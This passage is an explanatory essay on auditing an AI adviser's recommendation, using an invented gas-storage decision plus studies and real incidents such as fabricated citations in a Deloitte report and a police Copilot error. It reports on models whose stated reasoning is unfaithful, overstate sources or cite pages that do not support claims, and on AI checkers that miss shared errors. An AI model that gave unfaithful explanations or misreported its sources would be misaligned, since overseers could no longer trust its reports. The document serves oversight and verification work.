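People who apply ICD 203 do not always agree on whether a report meets it. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 humanities graduates and doctoral students had two hours of training, then scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems using a detailed rubric based on the directive. The intra-class correlation, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for a single rater's scores, which counts as poor. It was 0.61 for the average of three raters' scores, just inside the range that counts as good, and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

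Much of the disagreement came from the standard on charts and other visual material. When Marcoci and colleagues left that standard out, the figure for three raters rose to 0.76, about what six raters achieved with the full rubric. The raters were not intelligence officers, who might do better, but the problems were easier than real ones because each came with all the information needed to solve it.

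This is a good reason to have three people draw up the premise table separately and compare their versions. Their disagreements would at least show which sentences are ambiguous. The experiment measured whether raters gave similar scores, not whether the reports they scored highly had better conclusions, so agreement among the three would not show that a recommendation is sound.

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the directive into a test for AI systems. They score a system on each of the nine standards from 0 (it provides no information to meet the standard) to 3 (it meets the standard). A program that summarises documents would score well on separating information from judgment if it stated how many reports it used and linked to them, and if its makers documented the assumptions behind its data and model. It would score badly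 on alternatives if it gave only one summary of unclear material that could be read in several ways.

The scorecard gives buyers a useful list of questions, but its three worked cases are only illustrations and don't show that systems with higher scores give better advice. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit still treats it as an open research question how to verify whether a language model's work meets the directive's standards, including whether its claims trace back to their sources.

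Direct tests of AI on intelligence work are scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 studies and examined 48 in detail. More than twenty named hallucination (a model presenting invented material as fact) as a concern. Only one measured how often it happened in a complete system for open-source intelligence (intelligence from public or commercial information). That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. The studies mostly covered collection and analysis, with much less on verification and support for decisions, and they tested AI agents only when nobody was trying to mislead them.

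Results depended heavily on the test. One model scored 91% on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while human experts averaged 72%. But when other researchers had models follow an analyst's real routine of sorting material, searching further and writing a report, no model did acceptably on report quality or on describing complex attackers. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that analysts should keep responsibility for verification and reporting. Most of the studies with a known date are from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may well do better. The survey is better evidence that researchers have not shown AI can produce verified intelligence than that AI is unable to produce it.

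### When the stated premises did not produce the advice

A premise table, like a log of reasoning, may not describe what produced the answer. The adviser may have taken its 55% from the way the prime minister worded her question and then written reasons to fit. People do this too. An official who dislikes the supplier may reach his conclusion first and find reasons afterwards. Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from truth, since every premise in the table could be true and have had no effect on the 55%.

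Blasch and colleagues list faithfulness among the principles for explainable AI from NIST, the US standards institute. Faithfulness means that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. None of their nine scores measures faithfulness directly. A system could get high marks by linking every claim to a real document and stating its assumptions, even if it added the links and assumptions after reaching its answer.

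Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and these written steps can affect the answer. Palmieri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model solved more than twice as many mathematics problems after seeing examples with the working written out. But the experiment does not show that the steps include everything that affected the answer. A model could write five sensible steps about gas contracts and still recommend a cut because the question called the supplier a bully.

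The staff can test for this by changing what the adviser sees. They can remove the contract report from the file without mentioning it and ask the same question again. If the report matters as much as the adviser claimed, the adviser's estimate should fall well below 55%. They should run each version of the file several times, because a model's answers can vary between identical runs. If the invented adviser averages 55% with the report and 52% without it, the report probably did not produce the 55%. The staff can also keep the file as it is and reword the question neutrally. If the estimate then drops to 35%, the original wording was raising it, and that influence is missing from the table. The staff can run these tests only if someone recorded the original prompt, files and model version, which is a practical reason to follow the citation rules for AI.

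If the estimate barely moves, the other premises may support the conclusion well enough without the report. The adviser may also know about the contract from its training or another document, in which case removing the cable did not remove the information. Even if a premise does move the estimate, it may move it by the wrong amount.

If the tests suggest that the stated reasoning is not faithful, the premises are still worth checking, because a good argument for buying storage is good however the adviser came up with it. But the prime minister can no longer treat the 55% as the adviser's expert reading of those premises, so confirming them gives her little reason to trust that figure. She needs a new estimate based on the table itself. To get one, she could give the table, without its last row, to an analyst who has not seen the recommendation and ask for the chance of a cut. If the analyst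 says 30%, the analyst and the adviser may weigh the same evidence differently, or the adviser may have relied on something it left out. She should ask the adviser what it left out, if anything, before she spends 2 billion.

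## Choosing which premises to check

The premise table lists eight premises besides the synthesis, and the prime minister's staff may have time to check only two or three. They should start with the *decision-critical premises*, meaning those that, if false, would change which option is best. These aren't necessarily the premises that the recommendation discusses at length.

### Changing one premise at a time

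The simplest way to find these premises is *one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis*. The staff assume one premise is false, keep everything else in the adviser's analysis the same, and see whether the best option changes. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls this the most popular kind in the literature. In the invented case, buying storage gains 1.3 billion on average if every premise holds. The table shows what happens when one fails.

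| Premise that fails (invented) | What changes | Average gain from buying, in billions | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract report | Chance of a cut falls from 55% to 20% | 0.20 × 6 − 2 = −0.8 | Don't buy |
| Price of replacement gas | Avoided loss falls from 6 to 3 | 0.55 × 3 − 2 = −0.35 | Don't buy |
| Gas stocks | Avoided loss falls from 6 to 5 | 0.55 × 5 − 2 = 0.75 | Buy |
| Building time | Storage is late and saves nothing | −2 | Don't buy |

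The stock figure is the easiest of the four premises to check, and the only one that isn't critical to the decision. Staff who start with whatever they can look up quickly may spend their time on the wrong premise.

### What a check is worth

This table leaves out how likely each premise is to be wrong. The *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning whether a premise is true before choosing, takes that into account. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing the theory in 1966, although *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer's 1959 work for the usual measure, the expected benefit in money.

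The contract report is 80% likely to be true. If the prime minister buys without checking it, her average gain is

0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.88 billion.

If she checks first, she buys only when the report is true, and otherwise gains and loses nothing:

0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.04 billion.

The check is worth the difference, 0.16 billion. All of that value comes from the 20% chance of avoiding a purchase that would lose 0.8 billion on average. The lecture slides *The value of information* give this shortcut as a general rule: perfect information is worth the expected loss from taking the action that now looks best instead of the one that turns out to be best.

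The price estimate is 90% likely to be right. Assuming the adviser's other figures are correct, buying without a check gains 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (−0.35) = 1.135 billion on average. Checking first raises this to 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 billion, so the check is worth 35 million. Checking the stock figure is worth nothing for this decision, however likely the figure is to be wrong, because she would buy either way.

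The adviser never mentioned building time, but checking that premise could be worth more than checking any of these. If there is a 10% chance that the storage will be late, knowing for certain would be worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 billion, or 200 million. Nobody can know for certain, but a review by independent engineers might still provide a good part of that value.

All these figures are upper limits because they assume a perfect check. If the staff would catch a false contract report only half the time but never reject a true one, their check is worth 80 million. A check that delays construction may cost more than it saves.

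The order of the checks also matters, because if the contract report turns out to be false, the prime minister won't buy and there is no reason to check the price. The staff should also keep part of the budget for checking premises picked at random, because the adviser can't anticipate which ones those will be.

### Premises that matter only together

Suppose the supplier did not cut deliveries in the earlier dispute, and learning this would lower the chance of a cut from 55% to 35%. Buying would still gain 0.35 × 6 − 2 = 0.1 billion. A wrong stock figure alone would also leave the choice unchanged, as the table shows. But if both premises are wrong, buying would lose 0.25 billion (0.35 × 5 − 2). An analyst who tests the premises one at a time would miss this and treat an error in either as harmless.

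If each premise is 20% likely to be wrong, independently, checking either one alone is worth nothing, because the prime minister would buy regardless of the result. Checking both is worth 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 billion, or 10 million. That is a small sum here, but it would be larger if the two premises tended to be wrong together.

The more premises there are, the more combinations are missed by changing them one at a time. Saltelli (2016) calculates that for a model with ten factors, this method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The possible values can be pictured as a cube with the adviser's own values at the centre. Every one-at-a-time case lies inside a ball that just touches the cube's faces. With two factors, the ball is a circle that fills 79% of a square, but with ten it fills only 0.25% of the cube. Modellers often ignore this. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues,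 in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, found that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the possible values properly.

*Variance-based indices*, also called Sobol indices, let all the premises vary at once. Let *Y* be the result and *X* one premise. The first-order index is

Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*),

the share of the variance in the result that one would expect to remove by learning *X* alone. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, after learning everything except *X*. If the total is much larger than the first-order index, the premise matters mainly in combination with others.

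In the example, let *Y* be 1 if storage is worth buying and 0 if it isn't, and suppose only the stock figure and the earlier dispute are uncertain. Each has a first-order index of one sixth and a total index of five sixths. The two first-order indices together account for one third of the variance. The other two thirds comes from the combination of the two premises, which one-at-a-time analysis missed.

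Sobol indices are better for finding such combinations than for setting a budget. If *Y* were the gain in money, the stock figure would have a positive index even in cases where it could never change the choice. The standard formulas also assume that the premises are independent, which is doubtful when two of them came through the same ministry. But eight true-or-false premises have only 256 combinations, so the staff could work out the best option for each. They would need an estimate of the chance of a cut for each combination, and the adviser is the obvious source of those estimates.

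### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

These calculations cover only the premises on the list. Intelligence analysts and military planners have developed methods for finding premises that are missing from it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* includes the *key assumptions check*, in which analysts write down the assumptions behind a judgment and question each one. For example, they might ask why they believe the supplier would give up revenue for leverage, and what would make that false, such as a budget crisis in the supplier's country.

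*Assumption-based planning* also covers what to do about a doubtful assumption. The method comes from RAND, a US research institute, and Dewar (1993) presented it in *Assumption-based planning*, a report for the US Army. Planners first identify a plan's assumptions, then pick out those that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would significantly change the plan, according to The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning*, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail. This is a rough, verbal version of the value of information, which also combines how much a premise matters with how likely it is to be wrong.

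The other three steps in Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* are to set *signposts*, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing, and to plan *shaping actions* to keep it true and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure. For building time, the signpost might be a missed construction deadline. A penalty clause in the builder's contract would be a shaping action, and an option to lease a floating gas terminal would be a hedging action. These steps are most useful for premises that nobody can check before the decision, because a value-of-information calculation can rank those premises but can't show whether they are true.

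RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) observes that unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that leaders did not expect to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. The building-time premise is an example.

There is little evidence that either method improves judgments. The case for them rests mostly on their logic and on long use. Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, in *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, applied assumption-based planning to a subject where they thought both experts and ordinary citizens have trouble comparing options. That doesn't show that the method leads to better answers. Researchers would have to compare the accuracy of judgments made with and without it. Both methods are worth using because they take little effort and can turn up premises like building time, but their use is not a reason to trust a recommendation more.

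### When the adviser supplies the map

The largest weakness of this method is that the adviser supplied the figures for what happens when a premise fails. If those figures are wrong, the staff will check the wrong premises.

Checking the contract report is still worth 160 million if the prime minister gives the adviser's judgment only 70% weight, as before. She still buys if the report is true (her estimate of the chance is then 44.5%) and declines if it is false (20%). But if she comes to agree with the analyst who accepts all the premises and puts the chance at 30%, she declines even if the report is true, and the check is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if finding the report false would lower her estimate only to 45%, because then she buys either way.

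She could ask the adviser what would change its recommendation, but the answer may be unreliable. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven language models make predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000. They then asked each model to alter the case so that its prediction would change, and tested the altered case in a fresh conversation. On the income data, the alterations changed the prediction 97% of the time, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When asked to make a house look expensive, one model chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest alteration that would change the prediction, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%. An adviser that answers "I would no longer recommend storage if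 the chance of a cut were 40%" may therefore still recommend it at 40%. Newer models may predict their own answers more accurately, but the staff can test this answer by putting 40% in the file and asking again.

### The changed-premise test

In the *changed-premise test*, the staff change one premise, start a fresh conversation and check whether the recommendation changes as the adviser predicted. They can remove the contract report, as they did to test whether the stated reasoning was faithful, or replace the cable with one reporting that the supplier has confirmed the old contract. If the estimate falls only from 55% to 48%, storage is still worth buying, so the report is not decision-critical to this adviser, even if the adviser claimed it was.

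The test needs a control, because wording alone can change the advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law, and described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between yes and no. In a smaller test with three of the models, putting every probability into one standard wording cut the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%. The staff should also use one standard wording for probabilities, and should run a version that rewords the premise without changing its meaning. Only a change well beyond what rewording produces suggests that the premise itself matters.

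Some irrelevant changes have little effect. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional detail changed models' decisions by less than one percentage point, but those models had explicit rules to apply, and a minister weighing a gas dispute has none.

An answer that never changes is no better, since it can mean that the model ignored the evidence (*TrustJev*, 2026). *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) changed one word in programming tasks so that the correct solution was different, and only 54% of the models' answers changed in response. *TrustJev* pairs edits that should change a decision with edits that should not, and counts a model as correct only if it gets both right.

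*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) suggests that models respond much more to some kinds of premise than to others. In the experiment, four leading models decided whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. Tafveez then took cases where a model had skipped the inspection and changed one factor. Making the possible problem more severe changed the decision in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Raising its stated likelihood to 70% changed the decision in only 9% to 30% of cases for three models, and 66% for the fourth. One model mentioned the higher likelihood in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

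These percentages come from cases that Tafveez picked because a change could matter there, so they don't show how often each factor decides the outcome in general. The severe version also changed the kind of harm, to bias against a protected group, and not only its size. But the pattern is a warning for the storage decision, where the invented adviser's case depends on a probability. An adviser like these might recommend storage because the losses sound terrible, then cite the 55% in support. The staff can test this by lowering the chance of a cut to 20% and keeping the 6 billion unchanged.

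Citing a premise is weak evidence of using it, even in simple logic problems. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) changed premises one at a time in 50 artificial logic problems, with a reworded control for each. He found 30 cases in which a step in the model's reasoning cited a premise but did not change when the premise did. Not all of these apparent failures to respond are faults in the reasoning, because his main method can miss responses to premises that introduce an individual ("Alex is a wumpus"). Strategic advice is much harder to test this way than logic problems with known proofs.

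An adviser that passes this test by changing its estimate whenever a cable changes is using the cable, but it may not be judging whether the cable is believable. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in summaries of real medical trials with made-up words, household objects or poisons. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence and gave confident answers, and telling them to be sceptical helped only a little. The staff could include an absurd version of the cable, such as a report that the supplier will give its gas away for a decade, and see whether the adviser objects.

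### Rebuilding the decision independently

The staff can also check whether the recommendation follows from the adviser's own numbers. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, first asked models for the probability of an event, then kept the evidence fixed and varied only the costs of each mistake. Acting is right when the probability is at least

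cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act).

In the gas case, this rule gives the same one-third threshold as before. The small models in the study often acted against their own stated probabilities. They also changed those probabilities when given the costs, although the evidence had not changed.

Larger models' stated probabilities seem to match their decisions more closely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their separate decisions on medical diagnoses. The decisions revealed information about the patient that the stated probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a stated probability as a useful but inexact guide to the direction of a model's choices.

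The staff can also infer the rule behind the adviser's choices from the choices themselves. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this for medical decisions by inferring how a model must value each outcome. The staff could give the adviser 20 versions of the gas case with different chances of a cut and note the chance at which it starts to recommend storage. If it starts at 15% instead of 33%, it is giving weight to something that isn't in the premise table, perhaps a strong aversion to shortages. The prime minister may share that aversion, but she should know about it. A separate test would check how the advice responds to a change in her own preferences.

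These tests can show that the adviser is consistent, but a consistent adviser can still be wrong about what a reopened contract means. To check for that error, she needs a second set of estimates from another source. Models from different companies may supply one, since earlier studies summarised in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that models differ widely in their foreign-policy recommendations. A human analyst who has not seen the adviser's figures could also supply one, and is less likely to have learned from the same texts. Either should estimate how likely each premise is to fail and how much the chance of a cut would change if it did, so that the staff can recalculate the value of each check.

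Suppose the analyst thinks that a false contract report would lower the chance of a cut only to 45%, and that the storage has a 25% chance of being late. On her figures, checking the contract is worth nothing and knowing the building time is worth 500 million, compared with 160 million and 200 million on the adviser's figures. Building time ranks first on both sets of figures, so the staff can call the engineers before anyone settles the disagreement about the contract.

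## Checking facts and their sources

In the invented example, the prime minister's staff can confirm in minutes that the energy ministry's cable of 3 May about the transit contract exists, but they need much longer to find out whether the supplier has really reopened the contract.

### Following one claim to its origin

The staff should start with the cable itself, because the adviser's summary may be wrong. They find the passage the adviser relied on and compare its wording with the summary. If the official said only that the supplier "has asked to discuss" the contract, the adviser overstated this by writing that the supplier had "reopened" it. Stating a conclusion more firmly than the cited document supports is called claim smoothing.

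Next they trace the report back to whoever first knew. The ministry heard it from an official in the transit country, so the staff ask how he knew. They would then ask how his informant knew, and so on until they reached someone who saw the contract, but they can't trace it past the official because he won't name the person who told him.

Then they judge his access and motives. He never saw the contract himself, and his government would profit from new terms. His report could still be true, but it is worthless as evidence if he would have told the same story either way.

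The staff therefore look for someone who learned of the contract by another route, such as the pipeline operator or a lawyer who handled the papers. The papers themselves would be better still. Finally, they check that the report is still current, because the supplier may have dropped its demands since 3 May. They should write down when they checked each premise, since a stock level can change in a day, while a contract clause may stand for years.

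### Grading the source and the information

Military and police intelligence staff often record such judgments with the Admiralty system, giving the source a letter and the information a number.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
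| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

There are two scales because a source's honesty doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for judging, so they aren't the worst grades. If the ministry has never dealt with the official before, he gets an F. His story fits the supplier's past behaviour but nobody has confirmed it, so a grader might give it a 3, making the report F3.

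The letter can mislead because it usually reflects a source's overall record. An official who has been right for years about his own cabinet may know nothing about gas contracts. A grader may also give a better number because the letter is good. "Usually reliable" has no fixed probability, so the prime minister can't turn a B into the 80% that her calculation needs.

Two graders may also disagree. The trained raters who scored reports against the US analytic standards agreed poorly when each worked alone, and the Admiralty grades leave at least as much to judgment. Two people should grade the contract report separately and then compare their reasons. They should grade the official and what he said, not the AI adviser that relayed it.

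### Several reports with one origin

Suppose the staff also find a newspaper article and an embassy report, both saying that the supplier has reopened the contract. They seem to have three sources, but they have only one if the journalist and the diplomat both spoke to the same official. Intelligence analysts call this *circular reporting*.

Mistaking copies for confirmation can change the estimate a lot. The contract report is 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an independent source would be three times as likely to report a reopened contract if the contract had been reopened as if it had not. One such source raises the odds to 12 to 1, and a second raises them to 36 to 1, or about 97%. The chance of a supply cut then rises from 48% to 54%. If the article and the embassy report only repeat the official, the two figures should stay at 80% and 48%.

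An AI that searches the web can easily collect twenty pages that all rewrite one news agency story, then list them as twenty citations. Shared phrases, an identical mistake, or publication dates clustered shortly after one early story can reveal the copying. But careful rewriting removes most of these signs, so the staff still have to ask where each writer got the information.

### How well AI citations hold up

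*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. A program collected each citation with the claim it was attached to. The researchers then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the claim.

The eleven leading commercial models did well on the first two checks. At least 94% of their links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. But the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the models' claims, depending on the model. A staff member who clicks a few links and skims the pages would miss most of these failures. A newer model isn't necessarily better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77%, while its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 54%.

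Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall was about 42 percentage points, but the links stayed just as relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up their sources when they have more text to combine. Whatever the cause, a prime minister shouldn't trust a recommendation more because the adviser searched for longer.

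These figures warrant caution. The researchers work at PwC, a consultancy that may gain from demand for this kind of check. A model made the judgments, although people reviewed 50 to 100 of them to calibrate it. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, some of which the citation may not have been meant to cover.

An unsupported claim may also be true. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it, or left the matter uncertain. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a claim can lose its support on the way into a report. In many research systems, some AI agents search, others write notes on the results, and a lead agent assembles the final text. Hirsch and colleagues checked each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the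 lead agent introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were statements that its material didn't fully support. The rest were supported statements whose citation was missing or incomplete at some stage.

Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's copied excerpts were faulty 4% of the time, but its note-writing agent made errors in 71% of the sampled sentences. An AI judge also produced these figures, and it agreed with human verdicts on 76% of 50 test sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then gave the lead agent excerpts instead of notes and told it to avoid uncited material, which raised the share of supported claims by about 5 points. The staff can likewise ask the adviser to put the exact source passage beside each claim. They then have to confirm that the passage is in the source.

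### Checking the citation and checking the fact

*Citation checking* is checking whether the cited source supports the claim. *Open-ended fact-checking* is checking whether the claim is true, using any evidence the checker can find. A claim can pass either check and fail the other. If the adviser correctly copies a stock level from an old report and the level has since fallen, the source supports the claim but the claim is false. If it gives the right gas price but links to the wrong page, the claim fails only the citation check.

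AI reports do better when the checker can look for evidence beyond the cited sources. For *DeepResearchEval* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues collected 900 reports from nine commercial systems in 2025. An AI checker searched the web for evidence on each factual statement, whether or not it had a citation. It marked 59% to 82% of statements right, depending on the system, about 4% to 15% wrong, and the rest unknown. The systems and questions differed from those in Onweller and colleagues' test, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that AI reports contain many more poorly supported statements than false ones.

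The checker agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. Wang and colleagues re-examined 20 of the disagreements and judged the checker right in 70% of them. But the person who made those judgments had help from another AI model, which might make the same mistakes as the checker.

Some claims with no citation still have a source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI research reports, sorts claims by whether a checker can trace them. In its example, a sentence about the efficiency of solar cells has a citation. The next sentence explains the improvement and has no citation, but it depends on the first, so a checker can look in the same source. A later claim that the panels can survive a hurricane has no support earlier in the text. The staff can sort the claims in the gas recommendation the same way. They should ask the adviser about any of the last kind, because those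 give them no source to check.

Citation checking takes less effort than an open-ended check and works on private documents such as the ministry's cable, which no web search will find. But it can't show that the official was right. The staff should check citations first, then do an open-ended check on any premise that passes and is critical to the decision.

### Who should do the checking

A specialist who checks facts alone may do badly. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI research reports on questions from their own fields. Among the real claims, the researchers hid 143 whose correct verdicts they already knew. They made 120 of these by altering real sentences to introduce the kinds of error AI systems make, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow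 claims that the cited source clearly supported.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. At least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were therefore altered claims that they accepted.

AI verifiers then checked the same claims. When a verifier disagreed with the specialist's answer, it submitted its own verdict and evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After three rounds, each with a better verifier, accuracy reached 90.9%. The specialists didn't simply defer to the AI. In the first round, the AI was wrong on 23 claims that the specialists had originally judged correctly, and they kept the right answer on 19 of them.

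This suggests that AI should gather the evidence and a person should judge it. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI, because the specialists also had more time with claims they had already seen. The questions were also academic ones with a published literature, which a secret contract lacks. Still, the prime minister's staff could copy the procedure. An energy analyst would record her own verdict on the contract report, then read the AI checker's evidence, open the documents it cites, and decide whether to change her mind.

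Using an automated checker without a person is cheaper, since a specialist can take hours to check a single hard claim. Huang and colleagues' verifier scored 83% on their full set of test claims, at about $1.16 a claim, while older tools that match claims against short search excerpts scored 53% to 59%. But the test may have favoured the verifier, because earlier rounds of auditing had used it to correct the test's answers.

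### When adviser and checker share an error

In the first round of auditing, the specialists and the AI were both wrong on 16 of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of them. The procedure sent a claim back to a specialist only when the AI disagreed, so an error they shared was not rechecked.

The danger is probably greater when both the adviser and the checker are AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give a third. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model used to mark the others overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would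 have made the same mistake.

If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they have the same blind spots, both will miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI that reviews code written by AI. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Likewise, an AI checker that reads only the gas recommendation can notice a contradiction, but it needs the cable and the contract papers to find out whether the adviser misread them.

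Checking with a different model should help somewhat. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own errors than other models'. But a better adviser may also be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI verifiers had more trouble spotting wrong answers from stronger models, whose reasoning is coherent even when it starts from a mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and AI checkers both had the most trouble noticing a missing step in an argument. Either could easily approve a summary that doesn't mention that the official never saw the contract.

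The staff should therefore choose a checker from another company, give it the original documents, and hide the adviser's reasoning from it until it has reached a verdict. They should also have a person examine some of the claims the two AIs agree on.

### Invented sources in an Australian government report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report, published in July 2025, cited works that didn't exist, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors when he saw more than a dozen made-up points attributed to his colleagues, Accounting Times reports. He told a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* about them.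 Emails the department later released show that a senior official forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day, which suggests that the department hadn't found the problem itself.

Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The corrected report disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o system, though Deloitte did not blame AI for the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The recommendations did not change, and Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) maintained that the corrections had no effect on them. The department agreed, but Rudge argued in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another round of corrections in February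 2026.

Deloitte could be right about the recommendations. Its review compared the IT system with the policy and rules it was supposed to follow, and that comparison might support the recommendations without any academic literature. In that case, the invented references never supported the recommendations, and a reader who counted them as evidence trusted the report too much. Deloitte was also judging its own work. A check by an outsider, who tried to reach the same recommendations from the remaining evidence, would have been more convincing.

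### Police advice on a football match

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa football club to give Maccabi Tel Aviv fans no tickets for the teams' match on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of its account of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. After public criticism, the group asked the force for a written report so that it could reconsider its advice on 24 October.

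Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, later examined that report and listed eight inaccuracies in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). One was a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, which an interviewee traced to a search with Microsoft's Copilot AI. Most of the others distorted real events. The police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police said the only person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter.

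The force had ways to catch these errors but didn't use them. Its intelligence commander had no part in preparing the report, and some of the material never went through the intelligence unit. The officer who met the Dutch police threw away his handwritten notes, so nobody can now establish exactly what they told him.

*The Sunday Times* made the problem public in late November by asking the Dutch police about the claims. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable at first denied that his force had used AI, then admitted it in a letter to MPs. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), goes further than Cooke, citing confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and that senior officers then repeated them to the advisory group and to Parliament. Anyone who heard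 the same claim from several senior officers could easily have taken it for confirmed intelligence.

AI probably deserves less of the blame for the ban than some headlines gave it. The invented West Ham match first appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group's decision. Cooke found the force's spoken briefing on 16 October largely free of the later errors, although he thinks the commanders had inaccurate claims in mind when they recommended the ban. He concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the advice, meaning the force gave too much weight to evidence for what it already believed. There was also real intelligence about a risk of disorder, including calls among some local people to arm themselves.

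The recommendation stayed in place, and the IOPC (2026), the police watchdog, confirms that Maccabi fans were barred from the match. The match took place more than two weeks before the newspaper's article, so nobody had the chance to make the decision again with the errors removed. Checking a fixture list would have exposed the West Ham claim in minutes, and sending the draft to the Dutch police before 24 October could have caught most of the other errors.

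## Checking estimates and scoring interim forecasts

The prime minister's staff can look up a stock level or trace a cable, but the adviser itself worked out several entries in the premise table, including the cost of replacement gas and the chance that parliament will reject the supplier's terms. The staff can test some of these numbers today. They can score the forecasts only once the outcomes are known, and scoring is worthwhile only if someone prepared for it in advance.

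### Estimates that can be tested at once

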